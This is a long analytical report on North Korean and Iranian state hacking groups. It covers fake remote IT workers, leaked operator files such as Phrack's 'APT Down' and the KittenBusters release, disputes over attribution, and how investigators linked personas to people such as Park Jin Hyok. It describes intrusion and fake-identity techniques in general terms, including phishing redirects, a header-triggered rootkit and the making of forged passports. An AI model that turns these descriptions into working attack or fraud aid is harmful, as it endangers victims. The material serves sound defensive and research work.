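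Stykas found that the Contagious Interview operators went after cryptocurrency in almost every case and left alone other data they could reach, including health records at Boston Children's Hospital. His evidence comes from the servers he could see, so it would not show copies sent elsewhere. But the pattern fits a team whose job is to earn money.

This should offer a model developer little comfort. Marcus Hutchins of Expel points out that a North Korean espionage team could use the access that the cryptocurrency thieves keep. The NSA says other North Korean hackers already receive data that Kimsuky steals. There is no confirmed case of spies taking over one of these footholds. If a spy did, the victim might not notice the handover, because the spy would log in with the same working password.

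### Payroll records and stolen browsing histories

In April 2026 the cryptocurrency investigator ZachXBT published records of a different group, North Korea's fake remote workers. An anonymous hacker had broken into the device of one member, who called himself Jerry. According to cyberwarrior76, the records came from an internal payment site where workers reported their earnings to their handlers. They covered about 390 accounts and included chat logs and transactions.

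An attacker broke into the site, but its security was also weak. MGR Online's *North Korean IT Network Exposed* reports that the site's users shared the password "123456". Jerry belonged to a team of about 140 people that had taken more than $3.5 million since late November 2025, or about $1 million a month, which is roughly $7,000 per person each month. The site had a leaderboard of members' earnings. Jerry's files included an unsent application to a T-shirt company in Texas, offering 15 to 20 hours a week of website work at $30 an hour.

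Steady income suggests that some employers hadn't realised whom they were paying. We can't infer how many from the total, because the team also hacked cryptocurrency projects. ZachXBT considers the team less sophisticated than TraderTraitor, the group to which the FBI attributes the theft of about $6.3 billion from the exchange Binance in October 2026. Kim (2026) notes in *North Korea's best exploit is your org chart* that, by Binance's account, that operation ran for months and included a fake job interview. A weak password on a payroll site is therefore poor evidence about the habits of a group like TraderTraitor.

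Infostealers give a more direct view of individual workers. They send stolen data to criminals, who sell or share it, and security companies collect it. Hudson Rock's *How One Infostealer Infection Solved a Global Supply Chain Mystery* describes an operative who had got a job at the American cryptocurrency exchange Gate.us. The operative joined video calls with an outside compliance company to help define the exchange's checks against money laundering. If Hudson Rock identified the person correctly, the exchange had trusted a North Korean agent with part of its defences. Unlike the imaginary Ri's passwords, the records from this infected machine pointed to a particular victim.

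In December 2025 Hudson Rock described another infected machine, which it linked to the theft of about $1.5 billion from the exchange Bybit that February. The machine was infected with LummaC2, an infostealer that criminals rent to one another. The data it collected included an email address used a few hours before the theft to register a domain imitating a Bybit hiring test. Silent Push had already tied that address to North Korean operators. The machine's owner used Astrill VPN, set the browser to Chinese and put Korean text through a translation service. The machine also held professional programming software, a tool for disguising malware, and traces of work on fake Zoom sites.

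This is good evidence that the owner worked on North Korean operations, but much weaker evidence that the owner took part in the Bybit theft. The thieves got in through a supplier of wallet software, after compromising the computer of one of its developers more than two weeks before the theft. The domain, registered hours before the money moved, played no known part in that break-in. cyberwarrior76 describes two North Korean clusters that targeted Bybit at around the same time, which would explain the domain even if its owner was not one of the thieves.

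The infection did not help Bybit, which had lost its $1.5 billion about ten months before Hudson Rock described the machine. Researchers can search infostealer records for a known email address, but they first need a reason to look for it, which in this case came from an investigation of fake hiring sites.

### Iran's training videos

The best view of Iranian operators at work comes from May 2020, when IBM's X-Force security research team found more than 40 GB of files on a badly configured server. The team attributed the server to a group it called ITG18, which overlaps with Charming Kitten. The files included nearly five hours of screen recordings, apparently made to train new staff. IBM published its findings that July.

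The videos show an operator logging in to email accounts with passwords the group had stolen, deleting the warnings about a suspicious login, and copying the contacts, photographs and stored documents. For Google accounts, the operator uses Google's export service, which can also provide location history and browser data. The operator then adds the account to an email program so that the group can keep reading new messages. The victims included a member of the US Navy and an officer in the Greek navy.

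The group taught people how to keep victims from noticing a break-in. Login warnings failed here because the intruder got to them before the account's owner did. Requiring a second proof of identity, such as a code sent to a phone, worked better. When a stolen password wasn't enough to log in, the operator gave up and moved on to another account.

The operation trained its staff to delete login warnings but left the training videos where strangers could find them. IBM could warn the people it recognised, but the recordings showed thefts that had already happened. They also date from 2020, and the group's habits may have changed a great deal in the six years since.

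### Interviews and laptops built as traps

Researchers come across infected machines by accident, but when they set a trap they can decide in advance what to record. The bait for remote workers is usually a job or an identity.

In February 2025, as part of a months-long investigation, Heiner Garcia, a threat-intelligence specialist at the telecoms company Telefónica, invited a suspected North Korean to a fake job interview. The man called himself Motoki and claimed to be Japanese. Garcia had already linked him to a network of accounts on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. During the call, Motoki accidentally revealed links to other suspected operatives and then left in anger, according to *North Korean spy slips up, reveals ties in fake job interview*, Digital Money Box's copy of a report by Cointelegraph, whose journalists took part.

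Later that year Garcia's research group NorthScan built a more elaborate trap with two companies, BCA LTD and ANY.RUN, and they published the results in December 2025. Garcia posed as an American developer and answered a recruiter who wanted to rent his identity. North Koreans would apply for jobs in his name and do the work on his laptop, and he would keep a share of the pay. The recruiter asked for his identity documents, his social security number, his email and LinkedIn accounts, and access to the laptop at all hours.

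Instead of a real laptop, the researchers used virtual machines from ANY.RUN, which sells them for studying malware. Each was set up to look like a programmer's well-used computer, with a browsing history and the usual development tools, and connected to the internet through home IP addresses in the United States. The researchers could watch the screen and record every file and connection. If an operator seemed about to harm someone, they could slow the connection or crash the machine and pass it off as a fault.

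The operators first ran commands that list a computer's hardware and settings, then kept working. They installed Google's remote desktop program with a fixed PIN so they could return at any time, and connected through Astrill VPN. They added AI tools that fill in job applications and suggest answers during interviews, along with browser extensions that generate login codes. One left a note on the screen asking the supposed owner for his identity documents and bank details.

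An employer can use some of this, because a new hire's laptop shouldn't normally have an unexplained remote desktop program on it. But the employer will see the program only if it monitors the laptop. The researchers saw everything because they had built the computer to watch its user and already knew who that was.

In June 2025 a suspected North Korean operative applied through the ordinary hiring process for a remote job as an AI architect at Nisos, an American security firm that investigates North Korean job fraud. Nisos' *Exposing a Fraudulent DPRK Candidate* (2026) describes an applicant with stolen personal details, a new email address and a CV written by AI, who claimed to live in Florida. Nisos checked the application against public records, asked questions designed to test the story, and identified the applicant as suspicious before hiring anyone. The case gives AI companies some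 reason for concern, because many of them advertise similar jobs.

Nisos has also followed a whole North Korean cell since mid-2025. According to Nisos' *People, Process, Personas*, the cell's 22 operatives submitted more than 170,000 job applications between December 2024 and September 2025 and received 76 offers. The number of applications is 166,000 to 167,000 in the firm's press release, but either figure means roughly one offer per 2,200 applications. Operatives averaged more than 7,000 applications and three or four offers each.

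Most employers who turn down an applicant have no idea who the applicant is, so this is not a detection rate of more than 99.9%. They have filled the job, preferred someone else or never opened the application. The 76 offers are more informative, because each came from an employer that had considered the candidate and apparently not recognised the deception by then. Some may have found out before the first day of work, or in the first week.

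Traps are even less useful for answering the question. Garcia's team knew about the operators from the start, so they could not have gone unnoticed. The virtual machines did not belong to a real employer with its own alerts, busy managers and reasons to give a new colleague the benefit of the doubt. The study also covered only operators who fell for the trap. A more careful team might have recognised the decoy and left, and the researchers would then have recorded very little and might not have known whom they had missed.

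To measure how often employers notice, someone would have to track a known group of operatives in real jobs and record how long each job lasted and why it ended. A company could also test itself by hiring someone to behave like an operative, without telling its recruiters or security staff. It would learn whether its staff noticed and how much the tester could have copied before they did.

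## Leaked internal files and what they prove

When Stykas described the inside of Contagious Interview, other researchers had no files to check his figures against. In 2025, two groups of anonymous outsiders released internal files, one set supposedly from Kimsuky and the other from Charming Kitten. Analysts could use these files to test the leakers' claims, and many who read the "Kimsuky" files concluded that the operator was probably Chinese.

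### The workstation in Phrack

The 40th-anniversary issue of the hacker magazine Phrack, distributed at the DEF CON conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, included *APT Down* by two pseudonymous hackers, Saber and cyb0rg (2025). The article described data they had copied around 10 June from an operator's workstation and a rented server. They called the operator KIM and believed that KIM belonged to Kimsuky. The data came to 8.9 GB, according to The Diplomat's *China Hacked South Korea’s Government, But Was It Really North Korea?* (2025). Saber told the magazine that they had found it by accident.

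The workstation was a virtual machine running Deepin, a Chinese version of Linux. KIM had connected it to the main drive of the Windows computer it ran on, so anyone who got into the virtual machine could also read files on that computer. The copied files included about 20,000 entries of browsing history, a document full of working passwords, and a backdoor manual containing a warning that staff must use it only for its intended purpose.

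KIM used the rented server for phishing, tricking people into typing their passwords into a fake page. Its logs recorded attempts against South Korea's Defense Counterintelligence Command only three days before the copy. They also recorded attempts against the country's Supreme Prosecutor's Office and users of the web portals Naver, Daum and Kakao. After collecting a password, the fake page sent the victim to an address on the real website that always showed a login error. Because the error appeared on a site they trusted, the victim had little reason to suspect anything.

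KIM's phishing tool blocked visits from Google and from security firms such as Trend Micro, but its control page could be opened without the password. The page also accepted a fixed cookie, a short piece of text that a browser sends with each request, and the cookie's value was written into the code. Saber and cyb0rg say that anyone who knew the value could easily scan the internet for these pages and read the stolen logins.

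The malware was better. One program, a rootkit, ran in the core of a victim's Linux server and hid its own files, processes and connections. It monitored the server's ordinary incoming traffic for a secret combination of numbers in the technical header of a connection, then diverted that connection to a hidden program that gave KIM control. This meant it didn't have to open its own port, which a scanner might have found. According to the rootkit's Chinese-language manual, which DomainTools' *Inside the Kimsuky Leak* (2025) reproduces in translation, common detection tools can't find it.

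Every copy of the rootkit used the same secret numbers. Now that the numbers are public, a defender can try them on a suspect server and see how it responds, though Saber and cyb0rg warn that this remote test needs more work. They consider the rootkit trivial to find on the machine itself, which may be true for someone who has the source code, but its victims didn't have it until August 2025.

### Nearly three years in the government's network

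KIM's files also contained a great deal of stolen South Korean material, including source code for the Foreign Ministry's email system and thousands of certificate files that officials use to prove their identity and sign documents. KIM had written a program to crack the passwords protecting the certificates, and had tried similar passwords against the Unification Ministry, which handles relations with the North. The files also included internal passwords from the mobile operator LG Uplus. Saber and cyb0rg think KIM reached LG Uplus through a company that supplied its password and login-security services.

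The most serious find was a set of programs for querying Onnara, the platform on which South Korean civil servants exchange documents and memos, which isn't reachable from the public internet. The Interior Ministry, which manages Onnara, and the National Intelligence Service (NIS) confirmed the breach in October 2025. According to Korea Herald's *E-government holes* (2025), they found that hackers had used stolen certificates to enter through the government's remote-work network and had viewed data on Onnara from September 2022 to July 2025. The government hasn't established who did it, or whether one operator was responsible for the whole period.

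These intruders did make mistakes that the victim could see. Their many failed logins appeared in the system's records but triggered no alert. An attentive administrator could have used those records to find the intrusion at almost any point.

It isn't clear what finally exposed the intruders. Phrack's staff list a warning to the Defense Counterintelligence Command on 16 June, and further warnings on 17 and 18 July to the Unification Ministry, LG Uplus and the national agencies that handle internet security. In Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of the Interior and Safety*, an official says his ministry learned of the access "around mid-July" through the NIS. The military may have passed the June warning to the NIS, or the NIS may have found the intrusion by itself. The Unification Ministry told The Diplomat that it had already known of security weaknesses and dealt with them. At a parliamentary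 hearing on the telecom breaches, Kim Seung-joo of Korea University compared the government's intelligence capabilities unfavourably with those of two foreign hackers.

If the hackers' warning alerted the government, it came late. Saber said the pair had access to KIM's computer for around four months, according to TechCrunch's *Hackers who exposed North Korean government hacker explain why they did it*. If that access ended when they made the copy in June, they got in around February and told nobody in Seoul for about four months. They may have needed much of that time to understand what they had found. KIM's log shows attempts to reach Onnara on 11 May.

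The ministry then took several weeks to close the gaps. By its own account, it stopped intruders from reusing login sessions on 28 July and added a telephone check for remote access on 4 August. It cancelled the few leaked certificates that still worked on 13 August, five days after DEF CON visitors could first read about them. The ministry also says most of the certificates had already expired and the published certificate code came from a version it had stopped using in 2018. That limits future damage, but the government doesn't know which documents the intruders read or copied over those three years.

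### Was KIM North Korean?

The case for Kimsuky depends largely on domains and targets. KIM's files included web-server settings for a domain used in Operation Covert Stalker, a phishing campaign that the South Korean security firm AhnLab had attributed to Kimsuky. KIM's phishing pages used a second domain that AhnLab had also linked to the group. Naver and the Unification Ministry are regular Kimsuky targets, and one of the group's known programs steals the same kind of government certificate. The computer's regional setting was Korean, and KIM connected at about 09:00 and disconnected by 17:00 Pyongyang time.

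KIM's office hours prove very little, because nine to five in Pyongyang is eight to four in Beijing. Intel 471's *The Phrack leak* (2025) adds that North Korean state hackers are known for working much longer days. KIM's browser was set to Korean time, but Seoul and Pyongyang share a time zone, and someone attacking South Korean offices might find that setting convenient.

The domains are better evidence, though an outsider can imitate them. Intel 471 notes that attackers sometimes take over domains that another group has let expire. In *Detailed Analysis of Phrack’s APT Down* (2025), the South Korean firm S2W compared KIM's domains and addresses with Kimsuky's and found some overlap. But the timing and arrangement didn't fit Kimsuky's known operations, and KIM had used a public phishing toolkit that S2W had never seen Kimsuky use. S2W also found too little evidence to conclude that Kimsuky's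 malware had stolen the certificates.

KIM's language habits point to China. KIM used Google Translate to turn Korean text into simplified Chinese, the script used in mainland China, and read Chinese websites without translating them. Notes and comments in the code were also in Chinese. S2W found that KIM used Baidu's cloud storage, which requires a verified identity document such as a Chinese national ID card or a passport. The Diplomat reports that another firm, Spur, traced much of the activity to a proxy service used mostly by people in China.

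AhnLab also analyzed the files. Its *Larva-25010* concludes that the operator's main language is Chinese, that they don't speak Korean, and that they belonged to some kind of company, working from 9:00 to 18:00 on weekdays except public holidays. It also tags the case with the names of three hacking groups that researchers link to China. But AhnLab believes the operator collaborated with Kimsuky, which would explain the shared domains. AhnLab therefore doesn't accept the simplest version of the claim, even though its earlier research supplied much of the Kimsuky evidence.

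Saber and cyb0rg point out that KIM didn't work from 31 May to 2 June 2025, during China's Dragon Boat Festival, when North Korea had no holiday. This popular clue is weaker than it looks, because 31 May was a Saturday and KIM didn't work at weekends anyway. That leaves one missed workday, Monday 2 June, when KIM might have been ill. AhnLab's more general observation about public holidays is more persuasive if it covers several of them.

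DomainTools disagrees with most of this and has high confidence that KIM is North Korean, perhaps working from China. Its argument relies heavily on the Korean text in the files. For example, KIM ran text-recognition software set to Korean on South Korean technical documents, but anyone would need that setting to read them. The files also contain administrators' logs with Korean labels, but logs stolen from a Korean organisation will naturally be in Korean. DomainTools describes KIM as fluent in Korean, which is hard to reconcile with all the translating. An appendix to its analysis mentions researchers who thought KIM was probably a Chinese hacker imitating Kimsuky or working with it.

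DomainTools reasonably explains the Chinese browsing history by noting that North Korean hackers have long worked from Chinese cities such as Shenyang and Dandong, where they would use Chinese websites. But this explains much less well why a North Korean would need help with Korean.

KIM's choice of targets also weakens the North Korean theory. KIM looked at government and military websites in Taiwan, and AhnLab found scans for vulnerable systems in Taiwan and Japan. China has an obvious interest in Taiwan, whereas Intel 471 thinks North Korea has little direct reason to care about it. KIM also had attack code for a flaw in Ivanti's remote-access software, which Mandiant had seen in attacks it attributes to a suspected Chinese group, UNC5221. The code's instructions included "contact us if the exploit fails", so KIM apparently got it from someone who offered technical support.

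Saber and cyb0rg raise the possibility that KIM planted the evidence. One of KIM's domains pointed to an internet address associated with Kimsuky in November 2024, but it pointed somewhere else when KIM used it for phishing that December. The earlier address may have been a decoy, since anyone can look up where a domain points. It's much harder to believe that KIM faked the language evidence, because KIM had no reason to expect anyone to see thousands of private searches and translations.

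The language evidence should therefore count for more than the domains, and KIM was probably a native Chinese speaker. But this doesn't establish whom KIM worked for. Intel 471 thinks KIM was slightly more likely to be serving Chinese interests than North Korean ones, and may have been a contractor for both. Michael Barnhart, who charted North Korea's hacking units, told The Diplomat that the malware and servers didn't match Kimsuky's methods. He suspects KIM is a lower-tier operator aligned with China, and doubts Kimsuky needs to outsource work to foreigners. Saber believes KIM is a Chinese national who serves both governments.

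One of the most famous lapses attributed to North Korea may therefore not be North Korean. That makes the files weak evidence about Kimsuky's habits, though they are still good evidence that a state-linked operator with poor habits can steal from a government for a long time. The case also shows that attribution can be difficult even under nearly ideal conditions, since analysts had the operator's passwords, tools, search history and desktop and still couldn't agree on the operator's country after two months.

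### The KittenBusters files

At the end of September 2025, an anonymous group calling itself KittenBusters began publishing internal files from Charming Kitten in instalments on GitHub. They included personnel and performance records, malware source code, lists of servers and records of payments, including for hosting. The files showed the workings of something closer to an office, whereas APT Down had exposed one person's computer.

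Performance records may show what managers asked for, how they divided up the work and what they counted as success, which investigators can't learn from a server. But operators write these records for their bosses, and those whose standing depends on results have a reason to exaggerate. They might describe the theft of a few passwords as the compromise of a whole ministry, so analysts need to compare a claimed theft with the stolen data or the victim's own records.

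In one of several tests of the release, analysts compared the leaked source code with BellaCiao, malware that security firms had found in the group's attacks and described in 2023. The code matched, which is good evidence that the leak is authentic, but a skilled forger could reconstruct something like the source code from a captured copy of the program. The evidence would be stronger if the leak also contained an unpublished version that later turned up on a victim's machine.

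They also checked the payment records against Bitcoin's public ledger and found real payments, but a forger could have picked genuine transactions from the ledger and written an invoice around each one. It's harder to fake the connection between a payment, a particular server and a password that opens it. The leaked files included working credentials, which the leakers could have obtained only by controlling the accounts or by getting the passwords from someone who did. If other researchers had already seen one of those servers in a Charming Kitten attack, the leakers are unlikely to have rented it just to support a forgery.

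Together, the tests make a wholesale forgery very unlikely, but they don't authenticate every page. Someone with thousands of genuine files could add a few false ones, remove embarrassing ones or change a name, and the malware would still match. The names and ranks of individual employees therefore need separate confirmation, especially since a wrong name could endanger an innocent person.

APT Down is better corroborated because one of the victims, the South Korean government, confirmed part of it by finding the intruders' traces in its own systems. That evidence confirms the thefts but not KIM's nationality, just as a Bitcoin payment can confirm that someone rented a server without showing who used it.

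### Mailboxes, ministries and missiles

The KittenBusters files show that the group's operators monitored some victims' mailboxes for long periods and took government data in Jordan, Saudi Arabia and Dubai. The group's 2020 training videos had already covered mailbox monitoring, and the later files suggest that it was routine.

Even a careless group can monitor mailboxes effectively. The operator needs a working password or access to the mail server, and then mainly has to avoid drawing the owner's attention. If the operator keeps that password in an unprotected spreadsheet, pays for servers from a traceable wallet or describes the whole operation in a monthly report, the owner won't see any of it.

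If an operator is still reading a victim's new mail after months, the victim hasn't locked them out, but the leak doesn't show that every victim failed to notice the theft. A ministry may have discovered an intrusion and kept quiet, and Charming Kitten's staff might not know.

CloudSEK cautions against assuming a link between the stolen data and Iran's later missile strikes. A government building usually has a public address, so an attack on a country or institution that hackers had previously breached doesn't show that the hackers helped to aim it. Better evidence would be a record of the data going to military planners, or a strike on something that Iran could have located only from the stolen files.

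Some of the servers that DomainTools found still online weeks after the leak may have been abandoned with the rent paid in advance. Even so, their unchanged passwords let strangers log in and look for evidence. Saber and cyb0rg found that KIM's server passwords also still worked on the morning they published, about two months after copying them. But they had deliberately not warned KIM, whereas the Charming Kitten leak had been announced publicly.

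Such a delay could help the victims. An investigator might use a live server to identify more of them, or a hosting company might preserve its records before the operators delete them.

### Lapses and betrayals

The bad habits revealed by a leak didn't necessarily cause it. An employee with a grievance, or a foreign intelligence service with enough time and skill, could copy the files of a well-run hacking group. In either case, the leak itself wouldn't be evidence that the group had made an avoidable mistake, even if the published files revealed many.

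Nobody has established how the KittenBusters files got out. They include personnel records, payment records and source code, a range that suggests they didn't come from one ordinary operator's computer. Someone inside with broad access could have taken them, or an intruder could have reached several of the group's systems. A rival intelligence service would also have reasons to pose as activists. Keeping usable passwords in the files and failing to change them after the leak should count as lapses, but the leak itself shouldn't without a reliable account of its source.

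In a similar case in 2019, someone using the name Lab Dookhtegan published tools belonging to Iran's APT34 on Telegram, along with stolen passwords and the supposed identities of people who worked for the group. Security firms recognised the tools from earlier attacks, but that didn't reveal who had leaked them or why. APT34 kept operating, and years later researchers were learning about it from its reused SSH key and newly built servers.

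The origin of APT Down is disputed too. In War on the Rocks' *The Leak That Targeted the Leakers* (2025), Andrew Horton of the security firm Threat Canary accepts that the data looks genuine but doubts that Saber and cyb0rg are ordinary hacktivists (hackers with a political or moral cause). He argues that they didn't explain how they broke in, as hacktivists usually do. Their pseudonyms had almost no history online, they warned the victims first, and their article is organised like an intelligence assessment. Horton suspects that the leak was either a clumsy operation by the Five Eyes (the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) or an adversary's imitation of one, meant to make hackers distrust their governments.

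Saber says he and cyb0rg are hacktivists, and TechCrunch reports that he named Phineas Fisher, who hacked two spyware companies, as an inspiration. Horton uses Fisher as an example of real hacktivism because Fisher published a detailed guide to one of the break-ins. But Saber and cyb0rg had good reasons to disclose less, since they feared retaliation from North Korea and an account of their method could help identify them. Independent security researchers also commonly warn victims before publication, so the warnings don't show that a government was involved.

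Parts of the article don't look like careful intelligence work either. It prints passwords that still opened KIM's accounts, with a good-luck message to readers, and it reproduces private details of South Korean officials KIM had attacked. This evidence is too weak to support Horton's conclusion that the sophistication of the release rules out real hacktivism. He himself offers innocent explanations for some of the oddities, such as new authors or a wish to protect their methods.

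How Saber and cyb0rg got in matters more here than whom they worked for, but like Stykas, they haven't explained it. The exposure could have begun with a security lapse or a hostile breach. Saber said they found the data by accident, which suggests a lapse, but they could have come across the computer by accident and still had to break into it.

Whatever the answer, KIM made many mistakes. The connected drive and the document of passwords made the breach much worse once the hackers were inside. KIM also left an email address in a domain's public technical records. In 2023 the domain seller Namecheap disabled one of KIM's domains and asked for proof that KIM had permission to act for Microsoft or that the domain had nothing to do with the company. Namecheap had noticed a problem with a single purchase, while the government whose documents were at stake had nearly three years of failed logins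 in its own records.

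## How personas were traced to real people

Analysts couldn't agree on KIM's country, let alone KIM's name. To name the person behind a persona, investigators need a link between the persona and something that person did under their real name. Operators leave such links because a persona's email account usually needs a recovery address or phone number, someone has to open the account on a computer, and someone has to pay for the server. Many operators also chose a nickname on a programming forum years before they had any reason to hide it.

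| Link between persona and person | Who can normally see it |
|---|---|
| A name or handle left in a document or program | Anyone who has the file |
| An old post, tutorial or résumé under the same handle | Anyone who finds it |
| A recovery address, phone number or contacts list | The account provider |
| Two accounts opened on one device or from one internet address | The providers of those accounts |
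| A payment for a server or service | The seller and the payment company |

A security firm usually has only the first two kinds, unless an operator exposes a server or the firm runs a service the operator uses. American police can get the others from the companies that hold them, with a court order for account records or a search warrant for the contents of messages. If the company is abroad, the police may have to make the request through its government.

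Any of these links can lead to the wrong person. Colleagues share accounts and computers, and anyone can type someone else's name into a document's author field.

### The case against Park Jin Hyok

In 2018 US prosecutors charged Park Jin Hyok, a North Korean programmer, over the attack on Sony Pictures, the theft from Bangladesh Bank, and WannaCry, malware that locked computers around the world in May 2017 and demanded a ransom. FBI agent Shields (2018) sets out the evidence in *Criminal Complaint*. Investigators gathered it using about 100 search warrants for roughly 1,000 email and social media accounts, and about 85 formal requests to other countries.

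Park worked for Chosun Expo, a front company that earned foreign currency for the hacking unit Lab 110. From around the end of 2010 until late 2013 or early 2014, he was in Dalian, China, writing ordinary software for clients under his own name. In January 2011, a client received Park's résumé from his manager's email account, with his photograph, date of birth and university. The hackers used accounts in the name of "Kim Hyon Woo", which Shields considers an alias.

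The trail to Park starts with a Facebook account called "Andoson David". In September 2014 it posted links to malware on the pages of two actors in *The Interview*, Sony's comedy about Kim Jong Un. Its user had registered it with a Gmail account, tty198410. Google's records showed that the same device had accessed that Gmail account and others involved in the Sony operation. Facebook once sent tty198410 a genuine security alert. Six hours later, one of the other accounts sent tty198410 a near-identical copy that was addressed to one of the actors and had a different link behind the login button. The hackers were apparently testing a phishing email.

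The recovery address for tty198410 led to the persona, because its user had registered it in 2007 as Kim Hyon Woo. The user of tty198410 gave the same name when signing up with Rapid7, a company that sells software for testing network defences. Login addresses were less useful, because from September 2014 to May 2015 the user always connected through a proxy service.

A similarly named Gmail account, ttykim1018, connects the persona to Park. It was the only other account with access to a password-protected file in tty198410's online storage. Each account also appeared in the other's contacts list, and tty198410 had only two contacts. The ttykim1018 account had 41 contacts, two of which had a suffix that lets the sender see when someone reads an email. Those two were tty198410 and an account registered to "Jin Hyok Park". In an exchange saved in ttykim1018, one person introduced himself as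 Jin Hyok and discussed his engagement.

Park's group tried to keep its real-name accounts separate from its hacking accounts. But in September 2012 someone sent an email with the subject "From Jin Hyok" through the proxy service the hackers used, and in 2015 accounts of both kinds had logins from the same IP address in Switzerland. A security firm could have seen Andoson David's posts and analysed the malware, but almost all the evidence linking these to Park was in the private records of internet companies.

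### From Sony to Bangladesh and WannaCry

One of the Facebook accounts used against Sony has a fairly direct connection to Bangladesh, because it shared a device with another account whose user searched for Bangladeshi banks.

A hacked computer in Saudi Arabia is part of the evidence linking the attacks on banks in Bangladesh to WannaCry. In 2015 the group's Brambul worm, malware that spreads from one computer to another, emailed that machine's username and password to two collection accounts. Someone had opened one of those accounts on the same device as tty198410. That August the hackers used the Saudi machine to create an email account and sent phishing messages from it to several banks in Bangladesh. The messages were almost identical to ones sent to Bangladesh Bank that month. Malware used with an early version of WannaCry later received commands from the same machine.

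Two unrelated groups can break into the same computer, so this alone would be weak evidence. But Shields also describes shared code and encryption keys in the malware. In the three weeks before WannaCry spread, someone using a North Korean IP address repeatedly visited a blog where a researcher had discussed the Windows flaw WannaCry exploited. Plenty of security staff presumably read the same blog, so the visits add only a little to the evidence.

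There is strong evidence that Park belonged to the group, but much less about what he did in any particular attack. Shields concludes that Park was either the only user of the Kim Hyon Woo accounts or one of several. In spring 2015, someone else, claiming to be a former counsellor to Myanmar and Bangladesh, used one of the Sony accounts to discuss commodity shipments to North Korea with a man in Australia. The evidence linking Park to WannaCry's code is weaker still. His résumé listed the programming tool used to write it, but a great many programmers would list the same tool.

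A complaint also only has to show probable cause, and no trial has tested this one. The FBI's wanted notice, *Park Jin Hyok*, lists arrest warrants from June 2018 and December 2020.

### Three and a half years

Shields swore the complaint on 8 June 2018, just over three and a half years after the Sony attack became obvious on 24 November 2014. That was also more than two years after the Bangladesh theft and about 13 months after WannaCry. Prosecutors then kept the complaint sealed until September. The victims of all three attacks could tell they had been attacked without knowing Park's name, because their computers were disabled, their money was missing or they received a ransom demand.

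Some of the evidence existed before the attack on Sony. On 22 September 2014, two months before employees' screens went dark, Sony's file-sharing service sent a registration email to one of the hackers' accounts. Sony therefore had a record of the address, but at the time it looked like any other sign-up. Google and Facebook also had records linking the hackers' accounts, but nobody could search them usefully without first knowing which accounts were suspicious. An actor's staff could have reported the Andoson David posts that September, which might have given investigators a start, though people who manage film stars' pages must see many dubious links.

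### Names from a forum and a ransom note

Security firms have identified Iranian operators without warrants, mostly when the operators used their own names or old handles. In 2015 Check Point, an Israeli security company, gained access to the victim database of Rocket Kitten, an Iranian espionage group that had failed to protect its phishing server. The database listed 1,600 targets, including scientists, officials, journalists and human rights activists, according to Check Point's *Rocket Kitten*.

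One of the group's developers used the handle "Wool3n.H4T". SC Media reports that Check Point found the handle and a real name on programming forums, on the server, and in an online tutorial about a database attack method. A résumé reportedly in the same name listed phishing work.

Trend Micro had traced the same handle to a different possible name. According to *Rocket Kitten Showing Its Claws*, the company's researchers found the handle in the metadata of most of the group's malicious documents, which listed it as the last editor, and in the code of a keylogger, a program that records what someone types. They then found a hacking blog that used the handle, and suggested that the name signed under its two entries might be the developer's real name.

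Check Point's identification is better supported because the handle and the name appeared together in several places, including the attackers' server, whereas a signature on a blog is easy to invent. But the disagreement shows that publishing a name on this kind of evidence is risky, especially when the person named can't easily respond.

In 2022 the security firm Secureworks found a name in the metadata of a ransom note. According to Sophos, which now owns Secureworks, the attackers had deleted most copies of the note but left a PDF in the folder where they kept their files. The metadata gave the PDF's creator as "ahmad khatibi" and its creation date as 17 December 2021, in Iran's time zone. A LinkedIn profile listed an Ahmad Khatibi as chief executive of a company called Afkar System.

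US prosecutors charged Khatibi and two other Iranians that September. Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Offers $10 Million Reward for Information on 3 Iranians* reports that their alleged targets included a domestic violence shelter, local governments, accounting firms and utilities in Mississippi and Indiana. The charges make it unlikely that someone had planted a stranger's name in the PDF, but they aren't fully independent confirmation if prosecutors also relied on Secureworks' findings. They came about nine months after Khatibi allegedly created the note, which is quick compared with the Park case. But attackers use a ransom note to announce the attack to the victim, so its metadata couldn't have warned anyone much earlier.

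### The campaign hack and the 2026 sanctions

In 2024, the US Justice Department also acted fairly quickly against Iranian hackers who had stolen documents from people around Donald Trump's presidential campaign. The hackers had drawn attention to the theft by offering the documents to journalists under a false name. The campaign disclosed the hack in August, and in late September prosecutors charged three men whom they linked to the IRGC.

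A slower case followed in August 2026. Defense One's *Treasury sanctions Iranian hackers tied to critical-infrastructure breaches* (2026) reports that the Treasury sanctioned five Iranians. Prosecutors had charged four of them the week before in an expanded case over the Tehran-based Mabna Institute. The U.S. Treasury Department (2026) counts 17 defendants in that indictment, which the FBI announced on 18 August. A State Department statement reproduced in Iran Watch's *U.S. Implements Operation Economic Outcast Sanctioning Iran’s Military Activities, Cyber Threats* mentions only eight. These may be the defendants added to the nine named in the original 2018 indictment.

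The Hacker News' *U.S. Sanctions Iran-Linked Hackers Behind Critical Infrastructure Breaches* (2026) reports that three of the men are accused of most of the break-ins, which began by late 2023 and took data from American energy companies, defence contractors, hospitals and banks. If that's right, more than two and a half years passed between the first thefts and the sanctions. The Treasury links the group to Iran's intelligence ministry, but says some members also attacked Iranian companies for their own profit.

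The Hacker News also lists Behzad Mesri among those charged. The Treasury had already sanctioned him in 2018, over an attempt to extort the television company HBO, and again in 2019. If the new charges concern recent hacking, two rounds of sanctions failed to stop him. But the charges may concern things he did years ago, in which case they aren't evidence of whether sanctions work.

### Personas made in bulk

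Park's group used a few dozen personas and kept some of them for years, which gave investigators time to connect them. Newer North Korean teams can produce personas much faster. GitLab, which hosts programmers' code, reported on these teams in February 2026. It could examine their private projects because the teams had stored them on its service.

One team had at least 135 synthetic identities, supposedly from eleven countries, most often Serbia. It collected photographs from social media and AI image generators, then used a face-swapping site to make portraits of people who didn't exist. It put the portraits on fake passports from an illicit website, and used an automated Photoshop routine to remove the watermarks left on them because it hadn't paid. The team passed just over 40% of the identity checks it attempted with these passports on professional networking sites.

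GitLab knows about the 135 personas because the team accidentally uploaded its database in September 2024. The team had encrypted some of the entries, but its code on GitLab contained the key. The database came from an early stage of the project. The team became much more active over the next three months, so it may have created many more personas.

Investigators can link the 135 personas to one another because the team managed them all through one control server, even though the swapped faces and invented passports don't lead to a real person. They could identify all 135 as fake without learning any operator's name.

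To avoid mixing up its identities, the team built a tool that kept its own copy of each project and submitted changes to the client under the correct persona. This left the team with copies of at least 48 private codebases. The clients would have seen a programmer submitting work under the expected name. An employee with a false identity at an AI company could copy files in much the same way, if their job gave them access.

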